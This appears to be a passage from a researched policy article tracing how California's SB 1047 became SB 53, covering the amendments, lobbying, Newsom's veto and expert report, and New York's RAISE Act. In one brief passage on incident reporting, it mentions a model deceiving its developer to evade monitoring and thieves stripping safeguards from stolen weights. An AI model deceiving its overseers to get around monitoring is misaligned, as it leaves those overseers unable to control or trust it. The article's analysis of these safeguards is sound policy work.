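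Cloud companies, which include Google, got lower fines, a change Anthropic had not asked for. Under the July text, a provider that failed to check its customers faced the same percentage fines as a developer, or at least $10 million for a first violation. The final text cut the maximum for a first violation to $50,000 and let providers limit the personal information they collected. It isn't clear who requested either change.

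The concessions did not win over the trade associations. *Floor Alert* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sent to Assembly members on August 23, granted that the amendments had touched on perjury and the timing of tests, but said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. It still objected to the customer checks, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for models that others had modified. It compared developers to engine designers who are "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built with their engine. By then, the bill held developers to reasonable care and excluded harms that their models had not materially enabled.

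### Did the amendments gut the bill?

Some supporters of regulation thought Anthropic had weakened the bill on the industry's behalf. One critic, de Castro e Silva, said in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's AI regulation* that companies like Anthropic had used their influence to shift the focus away from strict testing before release. She argued that the bill was designed to make AI products safe before they reached the public, and that it could no longer penalize developers in advance.

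She was right about the fines. Suppose a developer skips its safety tests and releases a model that causes no harm. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have fined it $10 million or more. Under the final text, the state could only ask a court to order the tests. A company racing its competitors might accept the risk of such an order.

But the duties mostly survived. Developers still had to test a model before release, withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut it down. They still faced fines of 10 and 30 percent when a violation caused harm. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, wrote that the framework for holding developers liable was "still intact."

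The amended bill also gave the public more information. Under the July version, developers would have sent their full protocols and audit reports to the state, which would have published only summaries of its findings. The final text required developers to publish both documents, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The blogger TheZvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, considered this transparency the amended bill's main addition to existing law. Anthropic had asked for protocols to be published, so it did not use its influence only to seek lighter rules.

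The sponsors said they had kept what mattered. Calvin wrote that limiting the fines still protected public safety, and that an injunction remained available "when truly necessary." According to his overview, the state had also kept the Division's three most important tasks, which were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and setting rules for auditors. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, called the Assembly's vote "a watershed moment." Both were still campaigning for the governor's signature, so they had reason to play down what they had given up.

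On the whole, the bill's final text fits the sponsors' account better than the claim that Anthropic gutted it. The bill kept the ban on risky releases, brought the audits forward by two years, and still drew complaints from Anthropic. But removing pre-harm fines was a real loss, because they were the state's best way to punish carelessness before it hurt anyone. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the compromise. Some of the changes that Anthropic requested and Wiener refused, including the 15-day reporting deadline, became law a year later in SB 53.

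## How did a veto and an academic report lead to SB 53?

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May 2024 and gave its final approval on August 29. The Assembly vote was five short of the two-thirds majority that can override a veto, so the bill depended on Governor Newsom.

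### The campaign for the governor's signature

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. They included Google, OpenAI, Meta, trade groups, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Nancy Pelosi had also opposed it. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had warned in June that the bill would set a precedent for other states and cause "a huge butterfly effect." The sponsoring nonprofits, unions, actors and AI researchers supported the bill. Anthropic gave it cautious support, and Elon Musk's support was lukewarm.

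A Senate analysis listed over three times as many opponents of the bill as supporters. A small startup and a large union each counted once, so the ratio doesn't measure public or expert opinion. The list probably left out most of the researchers and AI company employees who had signed letters supporting the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said that venture capital firms had mobilized a network of AI companies against it.

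### Do Newsom's reasons hold up?

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, after what The Hill called weeks of skepticism about how he would act. His best-known objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Later events partly supported this objection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the academic report that followed the veto, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model.

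The obvious remedy for a bill that covers too few models is to cover more, but Newsom's veto left California with no such rules for any model. SB 53 also did very little about the smaller models he had worried about.

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions." This resembles Andrew Ng's argument for regulating uses instead of models. But the bill's main duties fell on the developer that trained and released a model, so a business using the model to summarize emails would have had little or nothing extra to do. SB 53 doesn't distinguish between settings either.

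Newsom also called adaptability "critical." SB 1047 was arguably more adaptable than its successor, SB 53, because it would have let a state board update the definition of a covered model by regulation. As enacted, SB 53 only has a state department review the definitions each year.

Newsom's demand for better evidence is more convincing. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He then commissioned such an analysis and signed a bill that drew on it. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that most of the safeguards the bill required amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Such a rule needs less evidence than a technical standard, but SB 1047 also barred risky releases, a much stronger requirement.

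### What moved him?

Industry lobbying doesn't fully explain the veto. Newsom seems to have objected to something in SB 1047 in particular rather than to AI regulation in general. In his veto message, he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also rejected the view, close to OpenAI's, that California had no role in regulating national security risks. CSET counted 18 AI laws that California enacted in 2024. Newsom signed one of them the day before the veto, requiring developers to disclose information about their training data.

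SB 53, which Newsom later signed, kept SB 1047's computing threshold but dropped its ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement, its oversight board and its fines based on the cost of training. Those provisions were probably bigger obstacles to his signing SB 1047 than the size of the models it covered. This is only an inference, because by September 2025 models had also become more capable and the US Senate had removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

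Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, correctly predicted the veto. He said Newsom regarded the tech industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy." Kovacevich was lobbying for a veto, but his explanation fits Newsom's stated worry about curtailing innovation. It also fits Pluribus News's reports that Connecticut's governor had stopped an AI bill by threatening a veto and that Colorado's had signed one reluctantly. Governors may listen more closely than legislators to warnings from large employers because voters hold governors responsible for the whole state's economy. This evidence doesn't show which opponent persuaded Newsom, or whether any of them did.

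### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three people to help lead the state's work on AI safeguards, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Stanford and Berkeley had already held an AI summit with the state that May, according to the office's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024).

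Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing. The group drew on both sides of the dispute over SB 1047. Joseph Gonzalez, who had helped lead the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser, and his fellow organizer Ion Stoica reviewed the draft. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had urged Newsom to support the bill, also reviewed the draft. To describe what models can do and how they might cause harm, the group relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led with 96 experts.

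The group released a draft on March 18, 2025, and invited comments. It received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and nonprofits each sending at least a quarter. The group summarized them without naming anyone, so it is hard to tell whether a given change came from a company or a nonprofit. In the final version, published on June 17, the group criticized computing thresholds more strongly, discussed whistleblower protections for people who aren't employees, and focused more on models that companies use internally. It also warned that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown since March.

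Newsom had asked for empirical analysis, and the group interpreted that broadly. It argued that governments can act on simulations, theory and historical comparisons as well as on harm that has already happened, just as people can know a nuclear weapon would be dangerous without watching one explode. This put the group closer to SB 1047's supporters than to the critics who had dismissed the risks the bill addressed as science fiction.

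Its main historical examples were tobacco companies, which confirmed privately that smoking was harmful while encouraging public doubt, and oil companies, which did much the same with their own climate models. The group concluded that AI developers should disclose what they know and that outsiders should check it, an approach it called "trust but verify." It said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

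Some commenters answered that AI companies already publish far more about their risks than tobacco companies did. They do, but a company can stop voluntary disclosures as soon as the facts become embarrassing. Others objected that the group had chosen mostly policy successes. This objection is more serious, because cases where regulation worked can't show when it does harm.

### What the group recommended

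The group set out principles for writing a bill but did not endorse any. It wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire training data, manage risks, protect model weights, and test models before release, and about the models' effects afterward. It cited an index in which 14 developers scored an average of 31 percent for transparency about reducing risks and 15 percent for transparency about effects after release.

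It also argued that developers can't find every risk themselves. Independent researchers are more numerous and varied, and have no commercial ties to the developers. But many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and researchers who do it anyway risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group therefore supported a "safe harbor," legal protection for outsiders who test models in the public interest.

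The group suggested protecting whistleblowers who report danger even when no one has broken a law. For example, a company might release a model without following its own safety policy. The group noted that covering contractors would increase accountability but also raise costs.

The group called incident reporting "adverse event reporting," a term from medicine. It recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also recommended starting with a narrow list of harms, because a broad one could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones.

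The group was more skeptical about thresholds. Training computation is easy to estimate in advance, but it doesn't show how widely people will use a model, and newer models gain some of their ability from extra computing when they answer a question. The group advised using training computation, if at all, as a first filter to find developers that deserve closer attention. It also wanted officials to be able to change the threshold number or replace the measure entirely.

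### How much of the report went into SB 53?

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblower protections and CalCompute, both of which came from SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37–0, so the vote is not evidence of support for the safety rules that were added later.

On July 8, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He then agreed to further changes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which explained them in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 16 hearing. The table compares the group's recommendations with the bill after both sets of changes.

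| Subject | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, mid-July 2025 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks and safeguards | Publish a safety and security protocol | Publish a redacted protocol |
| Tests before release | Disclose results and the role of outside testers | Public report with each new model | Tests required, but no public report with each model |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with a safe harbor for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030; no safe harbor | Yearly audits from 2026 |
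| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report in 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may also report | Developers report in 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law | Covers catastrophic risks and violations of the act | Covers dangerous models and violations |
| Threshold | Don't rely on computation alone; allow updates | 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue; attorney general may update | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; state board may update |
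| Public computing | Outside its scope | CalCompute | CalCompute |
| Liability for harm | No proposal | No new liability | Duty of reasonable care, with large fines if a violation causes harm |

Most of the duties in the July bill therefore came from SB 1047. The working group mainly gave Wiener a new justification for them, from experts the governor had chosen.

Some of SB 53's wording came from the group, which had advised judging a threshold by how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The July bill required the attorney general to consider these three criteria when updating the definition of a large developer, and the final law includes similar ones.

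The rules on outside testers also closely match. The group wanted the public to know how much access testers had before release, whether they were independent, and whether the developer limited what they could disclose. Wiener's bill required developers to publish all three.

Wiener also copied sentences from the group's summary into the bill's opening findings. One refers to leveraging "industry expertise," a phrase that came from the professors but could be mistaken for a developer's contribution. Findings impose no duties, so this copying had less practical effect than the other two borrowings.

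Elsewhere, the committee used the report to support provisions the group had not clearly recommended. Its staff cited the group's doubts about computing thresholds when they added the $100 million revenue test. They took that figure from a transparency proposal Anthropic had made a few days earlier. The group had warned against generic measures of company size, though it had also written that a revenue exemption could suit a law meant to protect startups.

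The staff also relied on the report when they added yearly audits, which Wiener's July 8 version lacked. The group favored outside verification, but it mostly described independent researchers testing models for dangers, while the committee's auditors would check whether a company had followed its own protocol. Because the group had noted complaints about too few qualified evaluators, the committee delayed the audits until 2030.

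The bill's other new numbers also came from outside the group. Anthropic had asked for a 15-day reporting deadline in 2024. The committee's amendments lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and set fines ranging from $10,000 for minor violations to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that endanger life.

The bill entirely omitted the safe harbor and two of the group's five disclosure topics, training data and effects after release. Omitting the two topics was reasonable for a bill about catastrophes, but omitting the safe harbor was not, because it would have helped outsiders find the dangers the bill was meant to reveal.

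Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both used the report to make their case. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53." The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups quoted it to argue that the bill relied too heavily on developers' size and demanded too much public detail about security. They also wanted the bill to follow its advice to focus on "marginal risk," meaning danger beyond what search engines and other older technologies already pose. Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that SB 53 didn't contain, possibly confusing the bill with SB 1047.

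### Why did liability disappear?

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and instead penalized companies for breaking its rules on disclosure, reporting and audits. In September 2025, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that the bill imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. Victims could still sue under existing law, which the bill's July text left in place.

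The working group discussed liability only in passing. It wrote that courts end up governing a new technology when legislatures don't, and that companies with open, verified safety practices would face fewer lawsuits. It did not say who should pay if a model helped cause a catastrophe. The group said it left out jobs and data centers because it understood Newsom's request to be about governing frontier models. It gave no reason for saying so little about liability, which is a central question in governing those models.

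This omission probably mattered, because to restore liability Wiener would have had to defend one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047 without the experts' backing. But the governor had already vetoed that bill, so Wiener might have dropped liability even if the experts had supported it.

### Did the commission give academics more influence than their letters had?

The academics' open letters had no documented effect on the wording of SB 1047, but the working group clearly influenced the wording of SB 53. The criteria for updating the threshold appeared in the bill within three weeks of the final report, and Wiener and the sponsors credited the group. CSET also partly attributed the main differences between the two bills to the report.

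Some of that influence came from the governor's authority, because Newsom could disregard a letter from professors more easily than a report he had requested himself. The sponsors emphasized his connection to the report. In Encode's announcement of the July amendments, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action described the new provisions as protections "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission."

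Newsom also chose the commission's leaders and set its task, which limits how much credit academics in general can take. He picked one of SB 1047's best-known critics and none of its prominent supporters. If he had asked Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell to lead the group, they would probably have written more about liability and mandatory safety standards, and Wiener would have had a stronger case for putting them in the bill.

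Even so, the group went beyond Newsom's views. It warned that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, though it was unsure whether they were. It also supported outside checks more strongly than the law he eventually signed does. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, influenced the group's report as a reviewer and through the international report he led.

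The commission also constrained Newsom, who would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on the expert advice he had insisted on before accepting a law. His office's announcement that he had signed SB 53 included a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). By then, legislators had removed the audits and cut the largest fine.

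## Who narrowed SB 53 before it became law?

Between mid-July and September 5, 2025, Senator Wiener accepted amendments that narrowed SB 53 in thirteen ways. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in an analysis for a September 11 hearing and wrote that they were meant "to address opposition concerns." The staff didn't say which opponents had asked for which changes, but the committee's July analysis reprints letters from opponents that show what they had publicly requested by then.

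On August 29, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in secret which bills go to the full Assembly, released SB 53 with an amendment that weakened it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Amendments on September 5 narrowed the bill further, with dozens of deletions and additions. The changes were so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee, which approved it 12–1. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

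### What the amendments changed

The table compares each of the most important changes with the closest public request. "July" means the bill with the amendments that Wiener and the committee agreed on for the July 16 hearing. "Trade groups" means the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations that joined its July 12 letter.

| Subject | July | September 5 | Closest public request |
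|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties; basic duties below that | OpenAI asked the state to spare startups but gave no figure |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, in tiers | $1 million for any violation | None for this limit |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Trade groups objected to counting contractors as employees |
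| Stolen model weights | Report any theft | Report only if death or injury results | None |
| Risks from internal use | Publish assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state | None specific to internal use |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general may change the definition | A state department may only recommend changes | Trade groups opposed the attorney general's power |
| Catastrophic risk | Covers a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Covers a single incident, with new exemptions | Trade groups asked for a narrower definition |

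Raising the revenue threshold did little to help the best-known developers. San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies above the new threshold: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The July threshold would also have covered all five. The change would mainly benefit companies that train a frontier model and have revenue between $100 million and $500 million. The trade groups had objected to any test based on a developer's size.

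The same amendment broadened the bill in one respect. Under the July text, a company below the revenue threshold had no duties, however powerful its model. The September text required every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, though only large developers faced fines over disclosure and reporting.

The September text lowered the maximum fine for the worst offenders but removed some protection for companies that made small mistakes. Under the July version, only a developer that knowingly endangered life more than once would have faced a fine above $1 million, the limit in the final law. A first-time offender that made a harmless mistake, such as filing a report late, would have paid nothing if it fixed the problem within 30 days. The September text dropped the tiers and the grace period and set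 a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on how serious the violation was. The trade groups had asked for a 60-day grace period, and in their September letter they complained about "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error."

The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, which left out many of the people who look for dangers in models. The committee's staff noted that the law would no longer protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. In a July letter, the trade groups had argued that calling contractors "employees" could cause disputes about their employment status. But they had also suggested protecting "covered persons," a new term that would include both employees and contractors, so the amendments went further than the trade groups had asked.

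The rules on internal use cover models that a company is running but may not have released. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use. Under the final text, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't check the company's reasoning. Wiener presented this confidentiality as one of the bill's protections for companies, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

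### When must a company report stolen weights?

The July text of SB 53 would have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 15 days if hackers copied the weights of its frontier model. The final law requires the developer to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

This delay matters because a thief could train away the model's safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, told San Francisco Public Press. The thief could then ask the model for help with a weapon and attack before the developer had to report the theft. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

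The amendments also narrowed the definitions of other incidents. A loss of control that damages only property no longer counts as an incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The July amendments had also required a report when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. That requirement was gone by September, although its removal isn't a separate item in the committee's list of thirteen changes.

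In a 2026 article, San Francisco Public Press wrote that the changes had turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation." This is accurate for the reporting rules on stolen weights but slightly exaggerated for the law as a whole. Developers must still report some deceptive behavior by their models before anyone is hurt, and large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

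None of the letters the committee reprinted asked for an injury requirement. The trade groups wanted lawmakers to "eliminate vague triggers" and to stop making developers report incidents in systems they don't control. Neither complaint applies to the theft of a company's own model weights. Lawmakers had reason to narrow the rule somewhat, since the July wording covered any "unauthorized access," which could include an employee opening the wrong file, but they could have fixed that by limiting the rule to theft and tampering.

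### Who asked for the cuts?

The trade groups' influence on the September text is the best documented. By a rough count, five of the thirteen changes closely match requests in their July letter, and three more match loosely. The five close matches are the loss of the attorney general's rulemaking power, the simpler definitions, the new exemptions, the less detailed disclosures and the removal of contractors.

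The trade groups called it contradictory to define a catastrophe as both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct," and the final text keeps only the single incident. The final text also contains three exclusions they suggested, for publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which a model had not materially contributed. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the senator had held discussions with TechNet, one of the groups in the coalition. In their September letter, the groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

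The remaining five changes have no clear match in the letter. They include the higher revenue threshold, the lower maximum fine, the confidential treatment of internal-use assessments and the removal of independent audits, which the committee had added only after the trade groups wrote their letter. So the letter explains many of the technical edits better than it explains some of the most important cuts.

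Governor Newsom's office also took part. At the September 11 hearing, Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration." Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so his office could insist on changes in a way no trade group could. But neither Wiener nor Billen said which changes the office wanted. It may have requested cuts it wanted itself, passed on companies' requests, or asked for the new duties on smaller developers, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models.

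Mebust gave a longer list of participants: the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions." The legislature later declined to release documents about the talks. The public record therefore doesn't show who asked for the $500 million threshold, the $1 million limit or the injury requirement for stolen weights.

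The origin of one earlier change is clearer. SB 53 had defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. At a hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said of the figure, "That seems like a lot," and her committee's July amendments lowered it to 50. San Francisco Public Press dates this change to September, but the July analysis already includes it. Bauer-Kahan, an elected official, therefore probably made the bill stricter in this respect, two months before the final cuts.

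### Where the developers stood

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position on SB 53 before the September 11 hearing. It announced its support in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (Anthropic, 2025) on September 8, three days after the amendments appeared. It had not been on the committee's list of supporters in July.

Anthropic said it would rather have a federal law but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and noted that it and several competitors already published safety frameworks. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back on testing and disclosure to compete. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill, because a law requiring what it already did would cost it little and prevent its rivals from saving money by doing less.

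Anthropic's public endorsement came too late to have caused the amendments, but the company was involved before then. Mebust said it had provided technical assistance. After Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic may have promised its support in return for particular changes, but no public document describes such a deal.

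Google took no public position on SB 53. Meta did not register one either, though it praised the law after Newsom signed it. At the September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position, and Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them." Their trade associations did take positions. CCIA, which received $7 million from Google in 2024, and TechNet both opposed the bill unless amended, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright.

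In 2024, 165 companies and organizations formally opposed SB 1047. The committee listed only six opponents of SB 53 in July and nine in September, counting those who would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill. Most of the opposition had disappeared before the September cuts, probably because SB 53 never contained SB 1047's ban on risky releases or its liability rules. The comparison is imperfect because major amendments to SB 53 appeared only days before each hearing, and some groups may not have had time to respond.

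### What did OpenAI ask for?

On August 11, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about California's AI rules without mentioning SB 53 by name. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it either signed a similar framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane suggested the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks.

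Lehane argued that the EU code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, so a state law would duplicate them. He also wrote that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some require sensitive information and national security expertise. These are reasonable arguments against requiring duplicate reports but weaker ones for exempting a company altogether, since a federal testing agreement might not require it to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers.

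Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar objection in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), saying that the proposal might have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key parts of the law. OpenAI's letter supports his claim. The company had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to work with CAISI, so it could have met California's requirements under its own proposal with little or no extra effort.

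The final text gives companies much less. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least as strict as California's and intended to address catastrophic risk. European rules don't qualify, and neither does a company's private agreement with a federal agency. Following a federal reporting standard doesn't excuse a company from publishing a framework.

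This clause was not in the July text, so OpenAI's letter may have prompted it. The trade groups also suggested in July that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks, though they were discussing which models to cover. If OpenAI influenced the clause, it got only a small part of what it asked for.

OpenAI appeared to have more success with its request to protect startups, but the evidence that it influenced the change is weak. *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI's public summary of its letter, urged the state to keep supporting smaller developers. The September amendments raised the revenue threshold less than four weeks later. But OpenAI proposed no figure, and protecting startups was already a common aim in the debate.

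### Did Anthropic get what it wanted in 2024?

SB 53 as enacted is closer to what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in a July 2024 letter (Anthropic, 2024) than any version of SB 1047 was. The table compares the letter's main requests with the enacted text of SB 53.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Enacted SB 53 | When SB 53 took this form |
|---|---|---|
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | July 2025 |
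| Let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain | The law lists topics; companies choose the thresholds and safeguards | July 2025 |
| Before harm occurs, focus penalties on publishing a framework, following it and being honest about it | Fines for breaking these duties and for not reporting incidents | Mostly July 2025 |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No checks | Never in the bill |
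| Delete the catch-all category of harm | No catch-all category | July 2025 |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Covers only certain employees | September 2025 |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | Excludes lawful activity of the federal government | September 2025 |
| Limit whistleblower protection to problems with the framework | Also covers catastrophic dangers | Not adopted |
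| Make developers liable if a flawed framework contributes to a catastrophe | No new liability | Not adopted |

Wiener had refused four of Anthropic's requests outright in 2024. SB 53 satisfied three of them: it set a 15-day deadline, required no customer checks and had no catch-all category. All three points were settled by July 2025, so the September negotiations can't explain them.

A September change to the protocol requirement made SB 53 stricter. The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol, and the final version added that it must also "comply with" it. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to act against companies that didn't follow their own plans, so its proposal helps explain this stricter requirement as well as the ways in which SB 53 was weaker than its predecessor.

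SB 53 adopted much of the lighter regulation that Anthropic had proposed in 2024. The biggest difference is that the bill left out the liability for catastrophes that the company had offered in return. Anthropic didn't mention the omission in its 2025 endorsement.

The similarities don't prove that Anthropic caused them. Newsom had vetoed a bill with stronger duties, and the experts he appointed had recommended transparency. Once Wiener decided to write a disclosure law, it would naturally penalize failures to disclose, whatever Anthropic had said a year earlier. For the two matches that date from September, the trade groups had made similar requests more recently than Anthropic had. Anthropic may also have correctly predicted what a governor would sign.

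Some of the September changes went against Anthropic's stated wishes. The amendments replaced the $100 million revenue threshold, which committee staff had taken from an Anthropic proposal. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage and made the required disclosures less detailed. Shortly afterward, Anthropic said in its endorsement that regulators should be able to update the rules and that developers should have to give more detail about their tests. There is no evidence that Anthropic privately asked for those cuts while publicly regretting them.

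### Should the sponsors have accepted the cuts?

Billen told the committee that the amendments addressed "good faith concerns," added transparency duties for smaller developers and brought the bill closer to the governor's expert report. The last claim is only partly true, because the experts had also favored independent checks on developers. He argued more convincingly that many companies had already promised to test their models and be open about the results, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises.

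Woodside called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy." He argued that because nobody knows exactly which harms AI will cause, a law that produces information can help legislators write better rules later. This is a good reason to accept low fines and flexible frameworks, but a poor one to accept the change on stolen weights, because reports of thefts are the kind of evidence legislators would need.

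The sponsors had already spent a year on SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and they also had to consider what would happen if he vetoed SB 53. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which groups concerned with the harms of social media sent to Newsom on September 24, warned against again regulating a technology too late. Economic Security California Action gave up less in the compromise because its main priority, CalCompute, survived unchanged. The group's director, Teri Olle, used most of her testimony to defend CalCompute.

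Critics replied that a weak law could leave serious dangers hidden. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of model weights "a huge, huge red flag" that authorities and the public should know about. San Francisco Public Press also noted that companies could black out trade secrets in their published safety plans, and the state would have no right to review what they had removed. The July text also allowed this, but its audit requirement, later deleted, would have let an independent auditor see the full documents.

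The fines are small for companies this large. San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five covered companies at nearly $5.7 trillion and calculated that a $1 million fine for an event with 50 casualties came to $20,000 per life. That calculation is misleading because the fine is for breaking the law's disclosure, reporting and compliance rules, not for causing deaths. Tsalidis defended even a low fine, saying that without any financial penalty companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply."

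The sponsors were probably right to accept the bill as a whole, since its main duties survived and the alternative might have been another veto. The cuts to theft reporting and contractor protection are harder to defend. Reporting thefts to the state in confidence would have been a very small burden for developers, and protecting contractors would have been only slightly more of a burden for honest ones. Both measures would have alerted officials to dangers that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

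## How did New York's RAISE Act come to copy California's law?

Governor Kathy Hochul, rather than the legislature, brought California's wording into New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a short bill about whistleblowers and public computing. New York's procedures let Hochul wait until December to make the change, and by then Newsom had signed SB 53, so she had a finished law to copy.

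### Where the bill came from

Assembly Member Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, introduced the bill, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes carried it in the Senate. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and had worked at the data company Palantir and at startups. In *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, he said that companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, also names SB 1047 as an inspiration. New York's bill did use SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds, its term "safety and security protocol" and a similar ban on risky releases.

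Bores's first memo on the bill listed four requirements for AI companies, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026): write a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Only the plan and the disclosures were still in the bill at the June vote. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that Bores said the industry refused to accept audits. He said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York labor law already covered most of the conduct.

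Companies influenced the bill before it passed. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading developers one draft in the fall of 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill. He said some responded in detail, while others, including California venture capital groups, declined to suggest edits and later spent money opposing the bill.

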